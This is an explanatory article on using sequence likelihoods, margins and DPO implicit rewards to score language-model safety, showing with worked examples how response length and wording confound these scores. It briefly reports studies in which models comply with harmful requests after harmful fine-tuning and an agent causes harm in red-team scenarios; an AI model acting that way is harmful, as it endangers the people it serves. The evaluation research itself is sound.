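# Length confounds when sequence likelihoods are used to score safety

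## How can the probability of a response be used as a safety score?

Likelihood-based safety scoring tests a language model without having it write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a chatbot produces its answers by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Researchers can also read the same probabilities for a text that someone else wrote. For example, they can take a harmful request, such as one for help with a phishing email, write one safe and one unsafe response, and check which the model makes more probable. Researchers use such scores to track models during training and to rank answers, and a widely used method of preference training has one built in. The weakness is that the probability of a text depends heavily on its length, and refusals are often a sentence long while harmful answers often run to hundreds of words.

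### From tokens to a log-likelihood

Models handle text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that typically holds tens of thousands of them. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ then follows from the chain rule of probability, which Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, write for language models as a product over positions. Because a product of hundreds of numbers below one soon becomes too small to handle, researchers take logarithms, and the product turns into a sum:

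$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This sum is the log-likelihood of the response, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the response is more probable.

The probability of a response can be measured by teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed response and reading the probability it gives to the actual token at each position, even if another token was more likely. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes the steps. The evaluator joins the prompt and response, drops the last token, runs the model once, keeps the predictions for the response positions, and adds up the log-probabilities of the response tokens. One run is enough because these models give their predictions for all positions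 at the same time.

Suppose the response is "I can't help with that", and that it splits into five tokens. With invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given everything before it | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| can't | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| help | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| with | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| that | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Whole response | 0.205 (product) | −1.58 (sum) |

If the model samples from these probabilities unchanged, about one answer in five will begin with exactly these words. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, five, gives a mean log-likelihood of −0.32 nats per token. In the second row, half of the probability after "I" goes to other continuations, and much of it may go to "cannot" or "won't", which refuse just as well. A model that refuses nearly every time can therefore give a modest probability to any one refusal.

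### The margin

A log-likelihood on its own is hard to interpret, so safety scores usually compare two. The margin is the score of the safe response minus the score of the unsafe response to the same prompt. With raw log-likelihoods as the scores:

$$M(x) = \log \pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x) - \log \pi(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x).$$

Suppose the unsafe response in the example is "Sure, here is how", which is also five tokens if the comma counts as one, with probabilities 0.05, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0036, so the log-likelihood is −5.63 nats. The margin is then about 4.04 nats, which makes the safe response about 57 times as probable as the unsafe one ($e^{4.04} \approx 57$). A negative margin would mean that the unsafe response is more probable. Over a set of pairs, one can report the average margin or the ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred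 response has the higher likelihood.

### The implicit reward in preference training

Preference training starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to these choices and then trains the language model to earn high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, begins with the same objective as the older recipe: maximize the reward $r$, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training starts:

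$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the two distributions lie apart, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which one can solve in turn for the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

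Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which would be hopeless, but it turns out not to matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference of the two rewards enters, and $Z(x)$, being the same for both responses, cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

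$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ is the implicit reward. When the safe response is the preferred one, writing out both rewards and regrouping their four log-likelihoods shows how the implicit reward relates to the margin:

$$\hat r(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - \hat r(x, y_{\text{unsafe}}) = \beta\,(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}).$$

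The implicit reward margin is $\beta$ times the amount the raw margin has grown since training began. At the first step the trained and reference models are identical, so the implicit reward margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair whose raw margin has grown by 10 nats has an implicit reward margin of 1 and a loss of about 0.31. Implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

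### The alternative: sample and judge

The more familiar way to measure safety is to let the model answer. A researcher sends it a list of harmful requests, collects the responses, and has a judge label each one. The judge may be a person, another language model, a trained classifier or merely a list of refusal phrases. What comes out is a measure of sampled behaviour, that is, of what the model does when it generates its own text. The standard figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels the response harmful:

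$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i), \qquad J = 1 \text{ if the judge finds } y_i \text{ harmful, else } 0.$$

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) defines the rate this way and reports the refusal rate separately, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead count an attack as successful whenever the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals.

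For a single prompt $x$, the probability that a sampled response is harmful equals the sum of $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all responses $y$ that the judge would label harmful (Kapoor and colleagues give the formula). Sampling gives a noisy estimate of the whole sum, while teacher forcing computes one term exactly. How well that term represents the others is an open question for each test.

### Why score without sampling

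The most obvious reason to use a response's probability is that it takes less computation than sampling responses and judging them. Sampling takes one step of computation per token, and the judge adds more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compared ways of measuring how likely a model is to give instructions for making dangerous substances. Computing the probability of one specific harmful sentence took a single pass through the model. Repeated sampling came closer to measuring what they wanted to know but took a lot of computation, and they used the less demanding measures for most of their experiments. They warned that the probability of one fixed output may not reflect the chance of a useful answer.

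Judges also introduce error. Across 91,090 responses to harmful requests, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a list of refusal patterns with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and found that they disagreed on 9,653, about 11%. In 8,917 of these, the response matched no refusal pattern but Llama Guard rated it safe. The gap can be much wider on complicated tasks. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), a red-teaming study of personal AI agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 46.0% of scenarios according to one judge model and in 23.6% of the same scenarios according to another. A margin on fixed pairs needs no judge at test time and uses the same two texts for every model. Someone still has to decide beforehand which text counts as safe, but they only do this once, and other people can check the decision.

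Log-likelihoods can also score responses too rare to find by sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding), it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them, but this took more than three million responses from that one model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when the probability of an event is well below $1/n$, the average over $n$ samples is almost always zero, so a probability of $10^{-10}$ looks the same as one of $10^{-20}$. Log-likelihoods have no such floor, and a response at −30 nats, which would appear about once in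 ten trillion samples, takes no more compute to score than one of the same length at −2 nats.

Probabilities can also distinguish between models whose answers look equally safe. Kapoor and colleagues tested four models on 100 harmful behaviours, and all four had an attack success rate of 0% under greedy decoding. The researchers then explored each model's most likely responses, had a judge label them, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. This method still uses a judge and doesn't compare a fixed pair of responses, so it supports the use of probabilities in general more than it supports any particular margin.

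Scoring a response this way requires access to token probabilities, and Biderman and colleagues observe that many commercial interfaces do not provide them. Most of the work is on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Where the scores are in use

One use is to score checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training. Hu and colleagues wanted to find the training examples that make a model less safe, so they needed a score with a gradient, which the attack success rate does not have. They took the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the first position of the response. Logits are a model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities, so this score compares the log-probabilities of two one-token responses. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first token for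 every harmful request in two of their three models and for about 85% of requests in the third. After 10 to 25 steps of fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, "Sure" had replaced "I" as the most likely first token in all three. The score began to fall when the attack success rate began to rise. This agreement is encouraging, but the phrase list behind their attack success rate includes "I cannot" and "I can't", so both measures respond to the same few words.

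*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) adds up the probabilities of 22 refusal openings. Harmful fine-tuning lowered this total from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. Wang and colleagues use the log-likelihood of one fixed sentence, "I can't fulfill that request.", to guide a search for harmless prompts that a model is inclined to refuse. They treat this likelihood as a proxy and check the result against the refusals the model actually generates.

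A DPO-trained model can also judge other texts. Given two responses, it is used to compute the implicit reward of each, and the response with the higher reward is chosen. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) evaluated many DPO models this way alongside ordinary reward models. Of the 740 prompts in its safety section, 490 call for a refusal. The other 250 are acceptable questions that contain alarming words, and the right choice is the response that answers them. These 250 prompts help detect a scorer that always favours refusals, which would get 66% on this mix. The largest Tülu 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 83.9%.

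The remaining use is as a training objective. If the preferred response in each pair is safe and the rejected one is harmful, minimizing the DPO loss widens the margin on those pairs, so the model learns to increase the score.

### Two responses that differ in more than safety

All these uses treat a difference in probability as a difference in safety, which would be fair if the two responses were otherwise alike, but they seldom are. In the refusal pairs that Lambert and colleagues built, the chosen text is a refusal and the rejected text is harmful content, so the two differ in content, wording and often length. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes refusals as a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability, with little variety of wording, and such stock phrases are easy to predict. Length matters because each extra token adds a log-probability to the sum, and log-probabilities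 are never above zero. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, note the resulting bias against long answers. Biderman and colleagues warn that choosing by raw log-likelihood may often mean choosing the shortest option, which is why various corrections for length exist. Safe responses also don't have to be short. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained its model o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking on safe completions, which help as far as safety allows. A model trained on safe completions may give a one-line refusal a low probability and still answer safely. A large margin may thus reflect a tendency to refuse, a short text, a familiar phrase or some mixture of these, and the margin alone is not enough to tell which.

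## What does the raw margin measure when refusals are short and harmful answers are long?

An invented example shows how much of a raw margin can come from length. Model S nearly always refuses a particular harmful request, and model C nearly always complies. Both are scored on the same two responses, a 12-token refusal and a 300-token harmful answer. For simplicity, the opening of each response is a single token. Each later token lowers the log-likelihood by 0.3 nats in the refusal, which consists of stock phrases, and by 1.0 nat in the harmful answer, which is harder to predict. These amounts are the same for both models, so S and C differ only in the probabilities they assign to the opening token. S gives the refusing opening a log-probability of about 0 and the complying opening −9, a probability of about one in 8,100. C gives the complying opening about 0 and the refusing opening −7,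 or about one in 1,100.

| Log-likelihood in nats (invented) | Model S, which refuses | Model C, which complies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: opening | 0 | −7 |
| Refusal: 11 more tokens at 0.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| **Refusal: total** | **−3.3** | **−10.3** |
| Harmful answer: opening | −9 | 0 |
| Harmful answer: 299 more tokens at 1.0 | −299 | −299 |
| **Harmful answer: total** | **−308** | **−299** |
| **Margin** | **304.7** | **288.7** |

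C complies almost every time, but both models have large positive margins that make them look safe. C assigns this refusal about $10^{125}$ times the probability of this harmful answer. Ranking accuracy does not distinguish the models, since both give the refusal the higher likelihood. Their margins differ by only 16 nats, a little over 5% of either margin, and one extra sentence in the harmful answer could raise C's margin by that much. If the answer had 316 tokens, C's margin would match the other model's 304.7. C's margin is negative only when the harmful answer has 11 tokens or fewer.

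### Opening, length and predictability

The same arithmetic works for any pair. Call the negative log-probability of a token its surprise, and call everything after the opening the tail. If $o$ is the log-likelihood of the opening, $n$ the number of tokens in the tail and $h$ their mean surprise, the response has a log-likelihood of $o - nh$. With $s$ for the safe response and $u$ for the unsafe one, the margin is

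$$M = \underbrace{(o_s - o_u)}_{\text{opening}} + \underbrace{\bar h\,(n_u - n_s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\bar n\,(h_u - h_s)}_{\text{predictability}},$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar n$ are averages over the two responses. In the example, the length term is 0.65 × 288 = 187.2 nats and the predictability term is 155 × 0.7 = 108.5 nats. Together they add 295.7 nats to both margins. The opening term is +9 for S and −7 for C, and nothing else in the sum depends on which model is being scored.

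How the margin divides between length and predictability is partly a matter of convention. Counting each extra token at the refusal's 0.3 nats, rather than at the average, attributes 86.4 nats to length and 209.3 to predictability. Only the total of 295.7 nats doesn't depend on this choice. A token lowers the score only if the model gives it a probability below 1, so a long text that the model has memorized could score higher than an original sentence of 12 tokens. In ordinary prose, however, most tokens are somewhat unpredictable, so longer texts usually score lower.

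The figure of 0.3 nats assumes a model that has learned to refuse. Stock refusals can be quite surprising to a model without safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that the original Llama-3-8B, before such training, gave a mean perplexity of 38 to the outputs of a version fine-tuned on fixed refusals. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprise, so this is about 3.6 nats per token. At that rate, a 12-token refusal would total a little over 40 nats, still far less than the 299 nats of the harmful answer.

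The opening deserves its own term because it largely determines what follows. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that a short refusal prefix strongly affects whether the rest of a response is safe, even in models without safety training. A measurement by Wang and colleagues shows how completely a change can be confined to those few tokens. They computed the log-likelihood of their fixed refusal sentence after each of 658 ordinary instructions, and again after a version of each instruction reworded to make the model more inclined to refuse.

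| Mean log-likelihood in nats | Ordinary instruction | Rewritten instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | −22.3 | −5.9 | +16.4 |
| "fulfill that request." | −2.2 | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Whole sentence | −24.5 | −8.4 | +16.1 |

The whole gain came from "I can't", and the rest of the sentence became slightly less probable. Wang and colleagues could see the change easily in a seven-token sentence, but 16 nats would be easy to miss in a margin that also includes a 300-token harmful answer. They chose these 658 pairs because the rewritten instruction did not produce a detectable refusal, so a refusal's log-likelihood can rise by 16 nats while the model still answers.

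### One text and the class it stands for

C almost always gives a harmful answer, but it assigns this one a log-likelihood of −299, a probability of about $10^{-130}$, because that is the probability of one exact text. A surprise of 1 nat per token is the uncertainty of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 299 such choices in a row lead to about $10^{130}$ different answers, which together take up nearly all of the probability. The same calculation for the refusal gives only about 27 wordings ($e^{3.3} \approx 27$), so S gives this particular refusal a probability of about 0.04, although it refuses nearly every time.

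The probability of a text is the probability of its class times the probability of the text within that class. If $y_s$ belongs to the class of safe responses and $y_u$ to the class of unsafe ones, the margin is therefore exactly

$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} + \log P(y_s \mid \text{safe}) - \log P(y_u \mid \text{unsafe}).$$

The ratio of the two class probabilities describes what the model does. If the opening fully decides the class, as it does in the example, the logarithm of this ratio is about 9 for S and −7 for C, which has the right sign in both cases. The opening term has the same values, because the probability of an opening already includes every response that begins with it. The other 295.7 nats reflect how many more ways there are to word a harmful answer than a refusal. Real responses within a class are not equally probable, but the equation still holds.

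Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub", which is not an option, takes up much of the probability, and the model may choose "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the correct option reads "U.S. of A." They conclude that ranking strings by probability favours answers with fewer paraphrases. In support, they used a dataset that let them score the same text for every option, which removed the effect of wording, and all the scoring methods they compared did well on it. When a refusal is paired with a harmful answer, the refusal has fewer paraphrases.

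*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition as the total probability of all the synonyms of an answer minus the probability of the one listed. In the example, this gives 0.96 for the refusal in S and almost exactly 1 for the harmful answer in C, so the competition seems to affect both texts about equally. But the margin is a difference of log probabilities, and on that scale the refusal, which holds 4% of its class's probability, loses only 3.3 nats, while the harmful answer loses 299. A long answer loses hundreds of nats this way even when the model is very likely to comply.

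Scoring a whole class of replies directly is fairly practical for refusals, because they have few wordings. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* collected the replies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 1,000 normal and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word beginning accounted for about 1% of the replies to normal instructions but over 20% of those to harmful ones, and half of Llama's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a preset list of refusals, and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* does much the same with refusal openings. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also uses such a list, with entries such as "I'm sorry" and "Samahani", but warns that the total is biased toward short sequences. Nobody could write a similar list for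 harmful answers, which have $10^{130}$ wordings. Recognizing them all automatically is also hard, because the best tools for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing are the models under test, which Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem" of evaluation. Adding up probability over sampled continuations partly gets around this.

### How long the responses are in real data

The 300 tokens in the example are realistic. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) examined 1,250 prompts and responses from a safety corpus. The responses, safe and unsafe combined, had a median length of 221 tokens and a mean of 311. The prompts had a median length of 21 tokens.

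Refusals vary in length and can be much longer than 12 tokens. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three kinds of safe response. The resulting models' refusals averaged 17 words after training on fixed refusals, 26 after training on the usual responses of an instruction-tuned model, and 71 after training on responses that explain what is wrong with the request. The last figure may be too low, because the researchers cut all outputs off at 100 tokens. A judge model gave the refusals averaging 17 words and those averaging 71 words the same mean harm score, 1.09 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. But the extra 54 words are at least 54 tokens, and at 1 nat each they would lower the raw log-likelihood by at least 54 nats, more than three times the 16 nats that separate S from C.

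In many preference datasets, the unsafe or rejected response is not the longer one. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that preferred responses were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used datasets, probably because annotators tend to like detail. Most such data concern helpfulness, and the pattern can differ for safety. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found no correlation between reward and length in a reward model for harmlessness, and suggested that this is because short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless.

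Some datasets made for safety work have almost no length gap between preferred and rejected responses. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred responses were only 16 characters longer on average, or about three words. Refusal rates were also nearly equal, at 72–73% on both sides, so a typical pair does not consist of a refusal and a harmful answer. A dataset with a small average gap can still include pairs with large gaps, and each pair's margin depends on the lengths of its own two responses.

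Researchers can also balance the lengths. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful preferences, assigned lengths when it generated 1,000 pairs of medical advice. The two sides average 221 and 235 tokens, a difference of about 6%, so harmful text does not have to be longer than safe text. At 1 nat per token, the remaining gap of about 14 tokens still adds up to about 14 nats, almost as much as the whole difference between a model that refuses and one that complies.

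### When the safe response is the longer one

Length can also make a safe model look unsafe when the safe answer explains its reasons or helps with part of the request and the unsafe answer is a single line. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safe response has 200 tokens, the unsafe one has 20, and every token after the opening one has a log-probability of −1 nat. A model that behaves like S, with 0 for the safe opening and −9 for the unsafe one, gives the two responses −199 and −28. Its margin is −171, so it looks unsafe although it answers safely nearly every time. A model that behaves like C gives them −206 and −19, a margin of −187. The two models still differ by 16 nats, but now both look unsafe. At 1 nat per token, the 9 nats that S gains from the opening are outweighed once the safe response is 10 tokens longer than the unsafe one, and the margin turns negative.

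Newer safety training makes such pairs more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains that OpenAI replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The reward is therefore 0 for any answer with a safety score of 0, however helpful, and low for a safe response that helps nobody. A bare refusal gets less reward than a safe response that offers more help, and the more helpful response is usually longer.

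The paper's examples show the difference in length. When a request about igniting pyrotechnic material made its harmful purpose fairly plain, o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Asked for the same information in more neutral words, GPT-5 wrote about 150 words. It declined to give the technical details, pointed to safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment, and offered to draft a checklist. Both replies begin by apologizing and declining, so most of the difference in their log-likelihoods would come from the text that follows in GPT-5's reply. These examples illustrate the difference but don't establish its typical size, because the prompts were worded differently and the paper gives no general statistics on length.

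Longer safe answers also change which class of response a test should measure. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts responses into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and counts the first two as safe. Suppose a model mostly responds with safe compliance. If the safe text in a pair is a stock refusal, the margin compares one wording of a refusal, which this model rarely gives, with one wording of a harmful answer. If the safe text is a full explanation, it belongs to a class the model does use, but that class has so many possible wordings that any one of them has a low log-likelihood, as with a long harmful answer.

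In RewardBench, the preferred response is a refusal for the harmful requests and an answer for the 250 acceptable questions. Lambert and colleagues used "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." as the rejected response when none of their models had refused an acceptable question. A raw log-likelihood would tend to rank a refusal this short above a full answer in both sets, which is right for the harmful requests but wrong for the acceptable questions.

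## Does comparison with a reference model remove the length effect?

Comparison with a reference model removes whatever the two models have in common. For models S and C, this includes all 295.7 nats that came from length and predictability. But training usually changes the probabilities of ordinary words throughout a response, and those changes add up, so a long answer can still determine the result.

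### The implicit reward, token by token

A log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so the implicit reward is one too:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

Every surprising token lowers a raw log-likelihood, but in a comparison with a reference model, a token contributes nothing if both models give it the same probability, however small. Suppose C is the reference model and S is the result of training it. The two models differ only in the probabilities they give to the opening tokens, so the contributions of the later tokens cancel, as the middle column shows.

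| Log-ratio of S to C in nats (invented) | Same tails | Harmful tail 0.06 nats likelier per token |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: opening | +7 | +7 |
| Refusal: 11 more tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer: opening | −9 | −9 |
| Harmful answer: 299 more tokens | 0 | +17.94 |
| **Margin** | **16** | **−1.94** |

The margin of 16 nats is exactly the difference in behaviour between the two models. Multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives an implicit reward margin of 1.6.

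In the last column, training has also raised the log-probability of each of the 299 later tokens of the harmful answer by 0.06 nats. This change is small and would, for example, raise a token's probability from 36.8% to 39.1%. The openings are as before, so S still complies only about once in 8,100 attempts, but the margin is now negative, as if training had made the model less safe. A drift of 0.054 nats per token is enough to cancel the 16 nats. The same 0.06-nat drift in the refusal would not offset this, because its 11 later tokens would add only 0.66 nats.

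Drift in the other direction makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose unrelated fine-tuning leaves C's openings unchanged but lowers the log-probability of every later token in both responses by 0.06 nats. The harmful answer has 288 more of these tokens than the refusal, so the margin relative to the original C is 17.28 nats. That is larger than S's margin in the middle column, although this model complies as often as before.

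The split between a class of responses and one text within it shows where the drift enters. Writing $\Delta$ for the trained model's value minus the reference model's:

$$M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}} = \Delta \log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} + \Delta \log P(y_s \mid \text{safe}) - \Delta \log P(y_u \mid \text{unsafe}).$$

The first term is the change in behaviour. The other two are changes in how likely the model is to use these particular wordings, and they can be large for a long text.

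### When small drifts add up

The drifts would not matter if DPO reached its exact optimum. The implicit reward would then equal the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, so length could affect the score only if the reward itself depended on it. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt could differ by at most 10 nats, whatever their lengths. But actual training uses a limited set of pairs, and the loss depends only on their margins, so it doesn't require the drifts to cancel in other texts.

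The DPO formula also contains no correction for length. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) develops a version of DPO that applies the Bradley–Terry model to the successive prefixes of a response and includes an explicit measure of length. Standard DPO is the special case in which every response is assigned a length of one. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) notes that when two responses differ in length, the gap between their summed rewards partly reflects length rather than quality. Its DPO training therefore uses the mean log-ratio per token.

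How fast the sum grows depends on whether the drifts share a sign. If each of the 299 tokens moved by 0.06 nats up or down at random, the typical total would be only about 1 nat ($0.06 \times \sqrt{299}$). Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state that the size of the implicit reward grows in proportion to length, which would require most of the drifts to share a sign. They consider this reward unreliable for identifying correct solutions to reasoning problems, where wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones. Their method for training models to assess their own reasoning, *LaSeR*, replaces it with a score computed from a single token after the solution.

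Drifts have a mathematical reason to share a sign, which depends on which model wrote the text. If the trained model wrote it, the expected log-ratio at each position is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which is never negative. If the reference model wrote it, the expected log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, which is never positive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applies the second case to whole responses. The reference model has usually been fine-tuned on the preferred responses, so they resemble its own text, and their implicit rewards can be expected to be negative and to fall during training.

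The same applies to safety pairs. A long harmful answer sampled from the reference model tends to lose implicit reward over its length as the trained model moves away from the reference, even if the trained model is just as likely to comply. A harmful answer sampled from the trained model tends to gain implicit reward. Two tests of the same model can therefore give different margins because their harmful texts came from different sources.

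### Length correlations before and after sampling

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly the implicit reward depends on length. They used the open model Pythia 2.8B and two preference datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and TL;DR, which consists of Reddit posts with short summaries. In both datasets, the preferred responses were only slightly longer on average than the rejected ones (79.6 against 75.7 tokens in the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries). They fine-tuned the model on ordinary examples, trained it with DPO, and then computed implicit rewards for the responses in the preference data and for responses the trained model generated to 256 held-out prompts.

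The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but on the model's own responses, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the reward (a correlation of about 0.55–0.68). This held even for models trained with a length penalty. The pattern was similar on both datasets and at several values of β. Park and colleagues conclude that the reward exploits length outside its training distribution, and they link this to DPO models' long answers.

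That explanation may be right, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it. The trained model wrote these responses, so the expected log-ratio at each position was zero or more, and longer responses had more positions to sum over. Some correlation could therefore arise even if training had taught the model nothing about length. The regression also combined responses to different prompts, while a margin compares two responses to the same prompt. The figure of 30–46% is good evidence that comparison with a reference model doesn't remove the length effect in general, but it is not an estimate of how much of a safety margin comes from length.

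The weak correlation on the preference data does not guarantee a weak correlation on safety comparisons either, because the preference pairs were nearly matched in length and came from the training distribution. A 12-token refusal paired with a 300-token harmful answer may be unlike anything in that distribution, in which case nothing in the training data would limit the drifts.

Some of the same researchers, in later work led by Rafailov and Chittepu, repeated the regression on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the weaker models, most clearly in the smallest, and when training kept the model closer to the reference. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on simple features such as length. Keeping a model close to its reference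 reduces the total drift, but may increase the share of it that is due to length. Nobody has yet shown that the pattern also holds for pairs of refusals and harmful answers.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a theoretical reason not to rely on a fixed set of responses. An attempt to remove one bias, such as length, from a reward may succeed, shift the problem to another feature such as expressed confidence, or overcorrect and make the model worse. They prove that all three outcomes can produce identical scores on a fixed test set, even when the evaluator knows the true reward. To tell the outcomes apart, the evaluator needs responses that the model produces after it has been optimized for the corrected reward. The theorem is about corrections to a reward and not about reference models as such, but Park and colleagues did get different results from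 fixed responses than from those the model produced after optimization.

### Scoring DPO models without their reference model

If the reference model is useful, removing it should lower ranking accuracy. Lambert and colleagues tested this on RewardBench by measuring the accuracy of 14 DPO models twice, once with the implicit reward and once with the raw log-likelihood.

| RewardBench section | Mean change without the reference (points) | Range across models |
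|---|---|---|
| Safety | −28.3 | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Chat Hard (trick questions and subtle errors) | −20.8 | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Chat | −0.3 | −16.2 to +35.8 |
| Reasoning | +3.2 | −1.6 to +13.7 |

Without the reference model, safety accuracy fell in every model and had the largest average drop. Reasoning accuracy changed little in most models and rose in 11 of the 14. Many of the reasoning pairs are two versions of a program that differ by only one or two tokens, so the effects of length and wording nearly cancel even without a reference model. Safety pairs usually differ throughout, and the reference model helps a great deal there.

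Length can't explain the whole drop in safety accuracy. A raw score that always chose the refusal would fail only on the acceptable questions, which could lower accuracy by at most 33.8 points. Four models lost more than that, so they must also have become less accurate on the harmful requests, where a bias towards short refusals would have helped them.

One possible reason is that some of the refusals are neither short nor predictable. For 200 of the harmful requests, Lambert and colleagues used refusals from GPT-3.5, which they found more varied and detailed than those from GPT-4. A model may assign such a refusal a low likelihood, especially if it seldom refuses. Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood corrects for unusual wording as well as for length, and we cannot separate the two effects using the table.

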